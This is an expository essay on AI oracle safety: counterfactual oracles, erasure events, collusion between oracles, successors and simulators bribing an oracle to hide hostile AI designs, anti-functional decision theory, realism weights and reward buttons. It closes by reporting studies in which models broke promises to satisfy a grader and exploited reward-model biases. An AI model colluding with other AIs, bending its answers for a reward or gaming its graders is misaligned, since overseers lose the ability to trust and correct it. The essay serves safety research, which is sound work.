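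Giving the baseline full weight also makes the oracle easy to bribe. Suppose the oracle adds to its own reward the reward of a sister oracle, which normally gets 0.5. Another AI in the company, which can see whether the oracle has started, wants the bent design. If it predicts that the oracle would submit one, it resolves to cut the sister's reward to 0 if the oracle fails to start. For a bent design, the total is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and the baseline is 0, so the oracle scores 1.2. For an honest design, the sister's 0.5 is in both the total and the baseline, so it cancels and leaves 0.8. If the oracle fails to start one time in a million, the other AI almost never has to carry out its threat. The oracle does have to believe the threat, but an AI that can rewrite reward records could easily carry it out.

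A simulator can also stage X. In a simulated episode, a simulated switch starts a copy of the oracle, and the copy cannot tell that switch from a real one. If the simulated switch had failed, there would have been no copy to reward, so the copy's baseline is 0 and the simulator's reward counts in full. The oracle therefore changes its design at the same thresholds as it would without a barrier. To counter staged events, Armstrong proposed tying the AI's objective to facts about physics that would take a simulator a lot of resources to reproduce.

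## Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer

Subtracting a baseline doesn't stop a successor from rewarding the oracle, because the successor exists only if the oracle ran. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle uses the same dependence to prevent this. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and people can't build a successor from a design they have never seen. So whenever the oracle can earn a reward, there is no successor to provide it.

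Each time the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether it can earn a reward. Usually it gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that. But with a small probability ε, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone, and an automated program scores it once the facts are known. The oracle's reward is I_E × R, where I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 otherwise, and R is the program's score. An oracle that always shut down unrewarded would be just as safe, but it would have no reason to answer well. With rare erasures, the oracle has a reason to answer well every time, because it can't tell in advance which answers the program will score.

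Suppose ε is 0.01. The honest successor design then has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and the bent design 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. The factor of 0.01 applies to both designs, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the oracle submits the honest one. The bent successor might want to repay the oracle in the other 99% of cases, but the oracle values those cases at 0 whatever happens in them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two worlds. The answer affects the actual world, where people read it, but the reward depends only on the other world, where nobody does, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

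This works only if the program can score a successor's design without running it. A trial run would create the successor in the only kind of world where the oracle can be rewarded, which is one reason such an oracle suits some questions better than others.

The design is easiest to apply to forecasts. If F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer, the program can score an unread answer as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by answering E(F|E), the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because each company made 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, made 7.8. The network learned only from erased forecasts,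 and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if no forecast were published.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an erasure, in machine learning terms, as selecting an episode for training. The selection happens after the system has answered, so a system that can't predict it can't behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Alex Turner objected in the discussion that a physical computer calculates the score, and the oracle might find a way to tamper with it. A system that optimizes for accuracy and one that optimizes for the score on the computer behave identically until they get a chance to tamper, so training alone can't distinguish them.

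### Two oracles that pay each other

The oracle has nothing to gain from its own successor, but it might gain from another oracle's. In Armstrong's scheme, two oracles each hide in their answer the design of a hostile AI that will reward the other. Suppose that both are counterfactual oracles, A and B, that each has an independent 0.01 probability of having its answer erased, and that both submit such answers.

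A cares only about worlds where its own answer is erased. In 99 per cent of those worlds, people read B's answer and build the hostile AI it describes. This AI takes control before the program scores A, finds A's answer in storage, sees that A kept its side of the deal, and makes sure that A gets a reward of 1. It may not even need to touch the reward record, since it could instead arrange events so that A's answer comes out as the best one. In the remaining 1 per cent, an erasure hides B's answer too. Nobody builds anything, and A gets the ordinary 0.7 for a bent answer. A's expected reward, given that its answer is erased, is therefore

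0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.997,

against 0.8 if both oracles are honest. B faces the same sum. The trade is cheap because each oracle does its part in worlds where people read its own answer, and it places no value on those worlds.

More generally, let h be the reward for an honest answer and b the reward for a bent one that nobody pays for. Bending is better when

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × b > h, or equivalently ε < (1 − h)/(1 − b).

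With rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the right-hand side is two thirds, so the company would have to erase more than two thirds of the oracle's answers to stop the trade. If the oracle hides the slant well enough to earn 0.79 instead of 0.7, the company would have to erase more than 95 per cent.

The hostile AI may also fail to reward the oracle. If it does reward the oracle with probability q, a bent answer is worth 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3q, which exceeds 0.8 once q is above about 34 per cent. Without any barrier, an ordinary oracle bends its answer for its successor when q is above 33 per cent, so the erasures hardly change the threshold.

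Two functional oracles that share a decision procedure bend, because each expects a reward of 0.997 if they bend and 0.8 if they stay honest. Causal oracles take each other's answers as fixed, so they have to estimate them. If A thinks that B will bend with probability m, and that the hostile AI will leave an honest oracle's reward alone, A expects 0.7 + 0.297m from bending and 0.8 from honesty, so it stays honest as long as m is below about one third. Armstrong counts a group of causal counterfactual oracles as safe, and they are if each expects the others to be honest. But if two such oracles are each confident that the other will bend, neither can do better by switching to honesty.

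If B is functional, it can exploit this by committing itself to the bent answer where A can see it, which sets m to 1 and makes bending A's best reply. Armstrong notes that B doesn't have to commit in advance. It can be an agent that would give the bent answer whatever A did, as long as A can work this out, and B has good reason to make itself easy to model. He compares this to extortion but thinks it is closer to trade, because both oracles end up better off. The distinction doesn't matter to a company that wants its oracle to refuse every deal.

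A company that controlled every oracle could avoid this by making them all causal or taking some simpler precaution, but other organisations may run oracles with different designs and weaker security.

### Companies that draw their own erasures

The trade depends on people reading B's answer while A's stays hidden. Let ρ be the probability that B's answer is erased given that A's is. ρ is 0.01 if the draws are independent and 1 if a single draw covers both oracles. Slanting its answer is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − ρ) to A, so A stops benefiting once ρ is above two thirds, or above 95 per cent if the slant lowers A's reward by only 0.01. A shared draw would end the trade, but rival companies would have to agree on one and lose all their oracles' answers at the same moments. They would also have to know about every other oracle that might take part.

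Even a single company can undermine its own erasures. Staff still want the answer that an erasure hid, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn them not to put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle may expect them to do so and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Its forecast would then be E(F|E₁), when the company wanted E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected value of F with both answers erased. In the successor example, staff would ask a second oracle for a design and might build it before the first oracle received its score. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think staff would probably ask again, perhaps in different words.

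They also describe how counterfactual oracles can influence the world together without making a deal. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but knows that people will see the other's. If people's belief in one forecast would make it false, the other oracle adjusts its own forecast to account for that, and the first then responds to the change. The process settles only when both reach a forecast that comes true because people believe it, which is the kind of forecast that counterfactual oracles were meant to prevent. Hiding one oracle's answer makes little difference when several others give much the same one. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* raised a similar worry about companies that each use their own random numbers, since each oracle could then learn from the effects of the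 others' answers.

Often several forecasts would come true if people believed them, and something has to determine which one the oracle gives. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, would take this choice away from the oracle instead of hiding its answers. He thinks counterfactual answers describe the wrong world, because anyone who reads the answer knows that nobody erased it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if believed. Heitzig's oracle reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result when readers adopt some part of the set and act on it. This rule determines the answer, so the oracle can't favour a forecast that suits it. But the method relies on the oracle's estimate of how people would react to each possible answer, and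 an oracle with a motive to mislead could slant that estimate. The method also covers only probabilities and statistics, not the design of a successor.

### Replying to a fixed default answer

In 2019, Armstrong proposed a repair called anti-functional decision theory (AFDT), which changes how the oracle decides. The designers first choose a default answer. The oracle assumes that its decision procedure gives this answer wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, and works out how every other agent would respond. It then holds those responses fixed and picks the answer with the best effects, as a causal oracle would.

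Suppose A uses this rule with the honest design as its default, and B is functional. If A is honest, its answer contains no hostile AI to reward B, so B would get 0.7 for bending and 0.8 for honesty, and B is honest. A takes B's honesty as fixed, finds that it would also get 0.7 for bending and 0.8 for honesty, and submits the honest design. B has nothing to offer A, because A never treats its own choice as evidence about B's.

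The designers have to choose the default carefully. If the default were the bent answer, B's best response would be to bend, A's best reply would be to bend as well, and the trade would go through. This resembles the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other. Armstrong observes that in such games the default becomes the final answer. A blank answer would be a safe default because B gains nothing from it.

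Armstrong also considered a version without a default, in which the oracle finds the functional solution and then changes its own answer if it can do better while everyone else sticks to that solution. This version defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't stop the oracles colluding, because the functional solution is for both to bend, and if B bends, A does best by bending too.

According to Armstrong, any number of counterfactual oracles are safe together if at most one of them doesn't use AFDT, and a mixture of AFDT and causal oracles is also safe. Two functional oracles can still trade, so a company that installs AFDT keeps its own oracle from trading but doesn't stop other oracles from doing so.

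He extends these conclusions to low-bandwidth oracles, which choose from a short list of answers and get their reward after people have read them, but only if the oracles answer at the same time and can't see each other's answers. If they answer in turn, even causal oracles can collude. Suppose the company is confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, and wants the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. It asks one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If the company can check and reward the first half before it runs the second oracle, there is no problem. If it can only check the two halves together, the first oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, knowing that the second will see it and has a reason to complete it. Changing the first oracle's decision theory won't stop this, because its answer causes the second's. Counterfactual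 oracles avoid this particular problem because the message takes effect only in worlds where people read it, and the oracles get no reward in those worlds.

AFDT also has trouble with a partner that only pretends to be committed. Suppose B always gives the bent answer, or appears to. In the first stage, A assumes its default and concludes that B will bend anyway, so in the second stage A's best reply is to bend. B therefore benefits if A believes B's answer is fixed. To resist, A has to recognize that if A really were honest, bending would get B 0.7 instead of 0.8. A also has to consider whether someone built B to be incapable of honesty for the sake of this deal. In that case A should ask how B's maker would have responded to the default, because B itself has no choice. Armstrong says the oracle must be vigilant about such tricks but gives no procedure for detecting them.

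An oracle with AFDT also acts on a mistaken model of other agents, because they respond to its final answer, which may differ from the default it assumed. An agent that understands the rule can exploit the difference. Armstrong accepts this flaw in exchange for refusing all deals. He adds that AFDT is a poor decision theory for an AI with good aims, and that an AI using it would try to replace it in any successor.

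### Assuming that every copy returned nothing

Another proposal came from the commenter whose share-price and crop-yield oracles release a hostile AI because each assumes that only it is switched off. The commenter suggested that each oracle instead make a stronger assumption, that its algorithm returns nothing wherever it runs. If the two oracles were of the same type, each would then predict a world in which no oracle of that type had answered, so its forecast would include no hostile AI.

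Someone objected that B doesn't automatically know that A has returned nothing, so whoever asks the question would have to describe B in it. The commenter replied that the oracle could identify B itself. While simulating the world, it would search for any process with the same logical structure as itself, including other agents' attempts to predict it, and delete that process's output. The commenter compared this to a simulation that changes the millionth digit of pi to 7 whenever anything computes it. Maths books inside the simulation would then show a 7 in that place, and their counts of 7s would be off by one.

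The idea resembles AFDT with a blank default, as Armstrong acknowledged. It removes the other oracle's answer from the forecast, so no partner can influence the forecast by appearing committed. But it depends on recognising the same computation in different hardware and code, and nobody in the discussion had a definition of "the same computation". The commenter also suspected that several oracles, each of a different type, would still be dangerous together. A's search would miss B if B worked differently, even if B could hide the same hostile AI in its numbers.

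Rubi and Johannes argue that oracles will avoid steering each other towards self-fulfilling forecasts only if they predict a world where oracles cannot exist. If an oracle assumes only that it doesn't exist, it can predict that people who want an answer will build another oracle, which will predict the same thing. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to assume that oracles cannot exist, because no real episode takes place in such a world. A commenter suggested assuming instead that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, which is closer to the actual world and gives people no reason to build another.

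Holtman found that AIs can behave oddly when they plan using an edited model of their surroundings. In one of his simulations, the model had no working input terminal, so the people in the model couldn't give the AI new instructions and physically attacked it instead. The AI's plans in the real world then took account of an attack that nobody was making. People in a world where every oracle falls silent might also act in ways that make the oracle's forecast a poor guide to our world.

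### Chains that reach back from a later AI

A hostile AI that nobody has built yet could use counterfactual oracles to get itself built sooner. Suppose a company asks an oracle a question on Monday, the program will score the answer on Wednesday, and a hostile AI will appear on Tuesday even without the oracle's help. If an erasure hides Monday's answer, the AI can take over on Tuesday, find the answer, and raise the oracle's reward to 1 if it contains a message that would have led people to launch the AI on Monday. The oracle therefore has a reason to include the message. In the 99 cases out of 100 with no erasure, people read the answer and launch the AI a day early.

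Suppose the company also asked an oracle on Sunday, with scoring on Tuesday. If an erasure hides that answer, people will still read Monday's answer with probability 0.99 and launch the AI on Monday. The AI can then reward Sunday's oracle before Tuesday for including a message that would have launched it on Sunday. If including the message lowers the ordinary reward from 0.8 to 0.7, Sunday's oracle expects 0.997 with the message and 0.8 without it. An oracle asked on Saturday faces the same choice, as does each earlier oracle. The incentive doesn't weaken as the chain lengthens, so the chain can reach back decades if each oracle's scoring period overlaps the next one's. Only the latest oracle has to rely on a hostile AI appearing without help. It gains from including the message if the chance of an AI appearing in time and rewarding it exceeds one third, as with a successor.

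The oracles in the chain can all be causal, because the payments reach them through ordinary causes, but the AI needs a less usual way of deciding. When it pays Monday's oracle, it is in a world where nobody read that oracle's answer, so paying can no longer help it there. It pays only if it chooses the policy that would have served it best across all the worlds it might have been in. This is a version of counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a predictor asks you for money after you lose a coin toss. Had you won, the predictor would have given you a larger sum, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing. With ε at 0.01, the AI pays in one world for every 99 in which the same policy starts it earlier. An AI that considers only what its actions will cause from now on wouldn't pay, so there would be no chain.

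Armstrong and his commenters suggested several ways to break the chain:

- **Pause after an erasure.** If a company uses an oracle with a 30-day scoring period and an erasure occurs, it stops using oracles for 30 days. Nobody then reads a later oracle's answer in the worlds the first one values. Clients could insure against the interruption.
- **Leave a gap.** If no oracle's scoring period covers a certain date, a chain that starts after that date can't reach the oracles before it.
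- **Score quickly.** If scoring takes a few minutes, a hostile AI would have to take over the world and pay the oracle within those minutes.
- **Cancel the reward.** The company shuts the oracle down with no reward if a takeover looks imminent. The oracle gets its reward as a stream that counts for much less as time passes, and a shutdown wipes out all of it. A late payment from the AI then isn't worth even a small risk of losing the early part.

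Pausing also blocks trade between oracles, if everyone who runs one observes the pause. But it could leave companies without their oracles for much of the time. If a company asks one question a day and erases one answer in a hundred, it can use its oracle for about 100 days between 30-day pauses, so it is without the oracle about 23 per cent of the time. If ten such companies pause together whenever any of them has an erasure, they are without their oracles about three quarters of the time. Pausing also doesn't stop a hostile AI that appears by itself during the scoring period from rewarding the latest oracle directly.

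Armstrong at first thought the chain could only hasten a hostile AI that was coming anyway, so preventing every such AI would be the best solution. He later doubted this, because two oracles with independent erasures can produce a hostile AI even if none was otherwise coming.

### Simulated erasures

None of these precautions deals with a partner that simulates the oracle. *Counterfactual Oracles* lists this among the problems the design doesn't solve. The simulator can run copies of the oracle's episode in which an erasure always occurs, so the reward always counts, whereas an erasure occurs in only one real episode in a hundred. Suppose the company asks N questions, so that the program scores about 0.01N answers, and the simulator runs M copies with a reward of 1 for bending. If the oracle thinks it is equally likely to be in any of these episodes, copies make up M/(M + 0.01N) of the episodes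 where its reward counts. Bending wins when that share is above one third, so the simulator needs only one copy for every 200 real questions. If the company makes erasures rarer to lose fewer answers, the simulator needs even fewer copies.

AFDT fails here too. An oracle that doesn't know which copy it is can ask what policy would be best for all of them, and then it reasons much as a functional oracle does. Armstrong proposed telling the oracle that it is in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that it should behave as if this were true even if it isn't. A commenter asked what distinguishes the company's box from identical boxes that a distant AI simulates. One suggestion was to have the oracle give zero probability to worlds that run inside another AI. But the designers would have to build that in before training the oracle, because a simulator can copy any instruction in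 the question.

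## Tying the objective to physical facts

A simulating partner can get past both the baseline barrier and the counterfactual oracle by faking the start-up or erasure they depend on. To address this, Armstrong suggested in the "Grounding the world" part of a follow-up to his barrier proposal that the AI's utility should count only in a universe that would take enormous resources to fake.

Armstrong's example is an AI that values human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last at least some number of trillions of years, and limits how fast information moves and how causes produce effects. To influence this AI through copies, a partner would have to simulate a universe of that kind for them. Armstrong argues that nobody could tell such a detailed simulation from the real world, and that the people in it would matter morally as much as anyone else.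 If the AI served them, it would still be doing what its designers wanted.

The condition on causes also makes it harder for a simulator to reward the AI. If the simulator intervenes to change a reward, that event has no cause inside the simulated universe, so the universe no longer meets the condition. The simulator could instead search for a starting state that leads to the reward without intervention, but it might have to run a great many universes to find one.

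Armstrong admits that every solution has a drawback. Any barrier against simulators has to stop the AI from acting as if it were in a simulation, which is a mistake if it really is in one. In the running example, a copy that submits the honest design to a simulator that rewards only bent ones gets 0 instead of 1. The people around the AI could lose too, because the AI would ignore the simulators' plan to end their world unless the AI did something.

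### Grading worlds by how realistic they are

In the simplest version, utility is a constant in any world that breaks the known laws of physics. The AI then acts as if every apparent miracle, however convincing, has an ordinary explanation, because its actions affect its utility only in worlds where that is true. Armstrong imagines the voice of God coming from all the electrons in the universe, which this AI would treat as an unlikely quantum fluke.

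To avoid building an AI that is helpless in such worlds, he multiplies U by a realism weight r(w). It is close to 1 for a very plausible world w, and much lower for a world that is miraculous or clearly simulated. Suppose the oracle thinks it has a 0.9 probability of being a copy, and that the simulator gives 1 to copies that submit the bent design and 0 to copies that submit the honest one. If r is the weight on simulated episodes, the two designs are worth

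honest: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × r × 0 = 0.08

bent: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × r × 1 = 0.07 + 0.9r

so the bent design wins once r exceeds about 0.011. Without the weight, it would win by 0.97 to 0.08. If the simulator only pays for bending and leaves honest copies their usual 0.8, r can be as high as about 0.056 before the oracle bends. If the oracle hides the slant well enough to earn 0.79, a simulator that punishes honesty succeeds once r is above 0.0011.

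If the AI can't influence r, the weight has the same effect on its choices as a change to its prior, the probabilities it starts with. This is because expected utility sums P(w) × r(w) × U(w) over all worlds, so r can be grouped with either the probability or the utility. At the threshold, the weight reduces the copies' 0.9 to 0.01, while the original keeps its 0.1. The oracle therefore chooses as if it had one chance in eleven of being a copy, the same threshold as without a barrier. It still believes the probability is 0.9, so this resembles effective disbelief, except that the AI can recover. If it sees something that could happen only in a simulation, every world it still considers possible has a low r, so the weight no longer favours any of them and the AI plans normally.

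The equivalence fails if the AI can change r. A forecasting oracle scored by −(F − o)² never scores above 0, and multiplying a negative score by a small r brings it closer to 0, so the oracle would gain by making its world look fake. An AI with positive utility would want its world to keep qualifying as real, and might avoid inventions that fall outside the physics in the definition.

Armstrong also advises giving U an upper limit that is easy to get within 10 per cent of. Otherwise a simulator could make up for a small r by promising an enormous utility. This is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a prize so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. The oracle's reward stops at 1 and an honest answer already earns 0.8, so a promise can add only 0.2. The limit does less against threats, since a simulator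 can take away the whole 0.8, so the oracle gives in at a fifth of the realism weight when the simulator also punishes honesty.

A bounded utility doesn't stop the simulator from running more copies. If the oracle thinks there are a million copies for every original, the honest design wins only if r is below one ten-millionth. The designers fix r before the simulator chooses the number of copies, so no fixed weight above zero is safe. The weight would have to shrink as the number of copies grows.

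Armstrong tells designers to give realistic worlds much more total probability than simulated ones, and to make sure that ordinary events don't change the ratio much. With r at 0.01 and a 0.9 probability of being a copy, the weighted odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of being the original. If the oracle then learned that computing had become cheap enough to make copies a hundred times as common, the weighted odds would become 9 to 1 in favour of being a copy.

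### Too costly to simulate, or excluded by definition

"This can't be simulated" may mean that the simulation would take too many resources to run, or that no simulation would count, however good it was. Armstrong's proposal relies mainly on the first meaning, since he accepts a perfect simulation as equivalent to the real thing. This is a strong defence when the AI values human flourishing over trillions of years. It is weaker for an oracle, whose episode consists only of a question, an answer and a number. A simulator needs little more than a copy of the oracle and a plausible question to stage one.

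Adding a requirement to the oracle's objective that its universe last trillions of years doesn't make the episode harder to simulate, because the oracle can't check in an hour how long its universe will last. The condition can still work because the utility function depends on how long the world actually lasts. If the oracle knows that a simulated world ends when the simulator's computer stops, it gives rewards there no value, even though it can't tell whether its own world is simulated.

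This leaves a gap, because the simulator's computer is itself part of a universe. If that universe obeys the known laws of physics and lasts for trillions of years, a copy running there is in a realistic universe, and its reward is physically stored in computer memory. Since r(w) is a grade for a whole world, the copy's reward counts in full. The threshold of 0.011 applies only if the designers instead grade the copy's immediate surroundings, meaning the simulated company and its staff, which requires a rule for telling when a computer is running a copy.

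A simulator can also reward the AI outside the simulation. Suppose an AI values paperclips wherever they exist, and expects a simulator in an ordinary universe to make ten real paperclips for each simulated one that a copy of the AI gives up. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy, it loses at most one paperclip by giving one up and gains five on average. The realism weight makes this trade more attractive, because it reduces the value of the simulated paperclip but not of the real ones.

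### Rewarding one particular button

Designers could avoid defining a realistic universe by tying the reward to a single event, such as someone pressing a particular button or a particular register in the company's computer changing from 0 to 1. *Reward button alignment*, an essay on AIs that want a button pressed, quotes a version of this idea from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is that a red button in a bunker never be pressed. The button could be made of Play-Doh, because it doesn't need to do anything, and the AI never has to find out what happened to it.

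This leaves a distant partner with nothing to offer the oracle, since a partner in another galaxy can't press a button on Earth. It does little to prevent a trade with the successor, which could press the button itself unless the objective counts only presses made before the company builds the successor.

Bostrom also suggests cryptographic reward tokens, secret keys that match ciphers built into the AI's motivation system. A successor couldn't forge a token, though it might steal one from wherever the company keeps them. A simulator wouldn't need to do either, because it could generate its own cipher and key and build the cipher into a copy of the AI. The AI finds a random-looking cipher in itself either way, so it can't use the cipher to tell whether it is the original.

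Whether the button stops a simulator depends on how the objective identifies the button. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define an AI's utility over its history of actions and perceptions, and the designer's utility over states of the world. To compare the two, they average the designer's utility over the states consistent with a given history, weighted by their true probabilities. An AI has to estimate those probabilities, and a simulator can influence its estimates.

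If the objective is the number that arrives at the oracle's input, the simulator can influence the oracle as before, because copies receive numbers too. Defining the objective in seemingly more physical terms, as the press of whatever button causes the number, doesn't remove this influence, because the simulator's switch causes the number a copy receives. If the oracle is 90 per cent sure that it is a copy, it is 90 per cent sure that "the button" means that switch, so it submits the design the simulator wants.

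The designers could instead describe the button without mentioning the oracle's inputs, as a physical button in a certain building on a certain planet. The oracle would then reason that if it is a copy, its answer never reaches that button, so both designs are worth the same. If it is the original, the honest design is better. It would therefore submit the honest design even if it thought there were a million copies for each original. To create a second button that fits the description, a partner would have to build a real planet with a real company on it. With this objective, a short episode does resist simulation by definition, provided that the AI's objective actually contains the description.

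### Who controls the most probable cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a simulator could take over an objective that refers to causes. Suppose an AI is meant to do what its programmers mean. It identifies the programmers as the people whose typing causes the keystrokes it receives, models what they really want, and acts on that. A distant superintelligence can simulate so many similar AIs that the most likely cause of those keystrokes is a simulation. The superintelligence can then decide what the "programmers" in that simulation want.

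Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if the AI reasons about what causes its inputs, if its preferences depend on those conclusions, and if it thinks distant superintelligences are likely to care about our part of the universe and to use a decision theory that treats their choices as linked to its predictions of them. The last condition matters because the superintelligence sends nothing to the AI and can influence it only through the AI's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence would be content for the AI to believe in copies that were never run. With the few resources needed to run the simulations, it might gain control of everything that AIs like ours would otherwise control.

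Yudkowsky concludes that most AIs shouldn't think about distant superintelligences. He is also wary of designs in which the AI's beliefs about its environment could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He prefers a check that depends on a direct input to the AI, because the programmers can control that input whatever the AI believes about its origin. This complicates the choice of objective, because an oracle that values the number at its input is easier for its programmers to correct, while one that values a described button is harder for a simulator to bribe. If the description picked out something other than the real button, pressing that button would no longer influence the oracle.

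Yudkowsky's article credits Paul Christiano with noticing the problem in a security context. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) had already touched on it. The text discusses attempts to define a person mathematically by the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour, and lists simulation by an agent with far greater resources among the problems. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's article, Christiano thinks it futile to stop sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that people can imagine, but is much more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the harm. He separates a weak case from a strong one. In the weak case, the AI makes a few mistakes because it takes simulations seriously, and people limit the damage by correcting the mistakes. He still calls this a very hard engineering constraint, since the mistakes could occur in every prediction system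 at once and last until someone steps in, but he thinks less exotic problems impose a similar constraint anyway.

In the strong case, the AI is perhaps 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano calls this a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should work out that it isn't. He also thinks an AI has gone badly wrong if it assumes it is equally likely to be any of the observers in its situation. Even AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that weighs every computable way of predicting its inputs, would include some simple predictors that reject the simulation argument. It might put the probability that it is in a simulation at 50 per cent or 99.999 per cent, but it wouldn't be almost infinitely sure.

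How fast an AI could learn this depends on how often it expects the simulator to intervene visibly. Suppose the AI is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation. If it expects a visible intervention in half of all episodes, it needs 17 uneventful episodes to conclude that it is probably real. If it expects one in a thousand episodes to contain an intervention, it needs about 11,500. If it expects simulators to copy the original with all its memories and to intervene only at the end of one important episode, uneventful days give it no evidence, because the copies remember them too.

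Yudkowsky doubts that the AI is making a mistake. If the AI can be hacked only when it correctly predicts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies of it, he expects them to run the copies, since simulating an early AI takes very little compute. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail, because the belief would be true. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a similar view that its author held while still unconvinced by the argument. On that view, if a sound way of assigning probabilities takes simulators seriously, people should too, and this isn't really an attack. The author later changed position somewhat.

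Yudkowsky's reply is stronger for an oracle that designs its successor. Christiano's correction works when mistakes are small and frequent, but a bent design may do its damage the first time. Without a barrier, the oracle bends its design once its probability of being a copy is above one third if the simulator only rewards bent designs, or above one eleventh if it also punishes honest ones, so even 50 per cent is too high. The realism weight has an advantage over Christiano's hope that the AI will learn better, because it changes what the oracle values and doesn't rely on the belief in simulators being false. A fixed weight still fails against enough copies, so the described button is the only one of these objectives that doesn't depend on the number of copies.

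### Whether training can reach the event behind the signal

Developers train a modern AI on examples and hope that it learns the right goal, rather than writing in an objective like the button described earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained to reach a coin that was always in the same place sometimes still went skilfully to that place after the coin was moved. Its training had never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the place.

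Researchers can look for this kind of error with test cases in which pursuing the substitute goal doesn't achieve the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method in mazes where a simulated mouse should find cheese. When a mouse did badly in mazes where the cheese wasn't in the corner, the experimenters also counted how often it reached the corner, to check that it was pursuing the wrong goal rather than getting lost.

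A test case that separates the button from the reward is much harder to build, for the reason Alex Turner gave about accuracy and the recorded score. A developer can train an AI to ignore a false number on a screen by basing the real reward on the button, but the button still teaches the AI only through the reward. Similarly, Redwood Research compares an AI that wants a high reward for the episode, one that wants a high return on each action, and one that wants developers to deploy it. The first two behave identically when the only reward comes at the end of an episode. An AI might also care about the exact value that the training algorithm uses, in which case it would overwrite that value if it could, even if the company's log still showed a low reward.

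*Reward button alignment* is more optimistic about the button, which it compares to an addictive drug for an AI that keeps learning as it acts. If the AI already understands the world, sees the press on video just before each reward, and has no strong competing drives, a few presses should be enough to make it want more. It is easier to make an AI want a press than an abstract aim such as helpfulness, because the press is a visible event that reliably comes before the reward. If the AI started to want other red buttons pressed, or to see a video of the press, it would learn that these bring no reward and stop wanting them.

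However, a simulator that copies the AI exactly can supply the reward along with the picture, so this kind of learning gives the AI no reason to prefer the real button. The essay itself calls the method a terrible plan because a sufficiently capable AI would seize the button.

Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can push a language model towards satisfying whatever scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. They made two copies of a saved version and trained each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then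 faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

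These models' behaviour depends on what they believe about their grader, and a simulator would try to shape that belief. The study doesn't settle whether they pursue the number or the grader's approval, and it covers versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also finds that, as this kind of training went on, a model relied more on hints about reward than on direct instructions. The paper describes an initial suspicion that the model was trying to work out whether scenarios were real, but that question didn't seem particularly important to the model. An oracle that was similarly indifferent would treat a simulated reward like any other.

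Training can give a model an objective that it pursues beyond its training examples. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers taught Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that the models used to score AI answers have 52 biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others it had never practised, apparently because it had learned the general objective the researchers intended, which was to score highly. This is encouraging for designers who want to train a model to value a described button, but here the target was the score itself, so every reward the model received reinforced that objective.

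Højmark and colleagues' method could show whether a model values a real event more than a simulated one. Developers could train one copy on documents in which the company's graders prefer one coding style and simulated graders prefer another, and train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model valued only the real grade, both copies should follow the company's graders, even when the documents said that most episodes were simulated. Developers would have to instil these beliefs through training documents, because when a prompt states a grader's preference, models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and answer accordingly.

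## Giving simulated copies no weight

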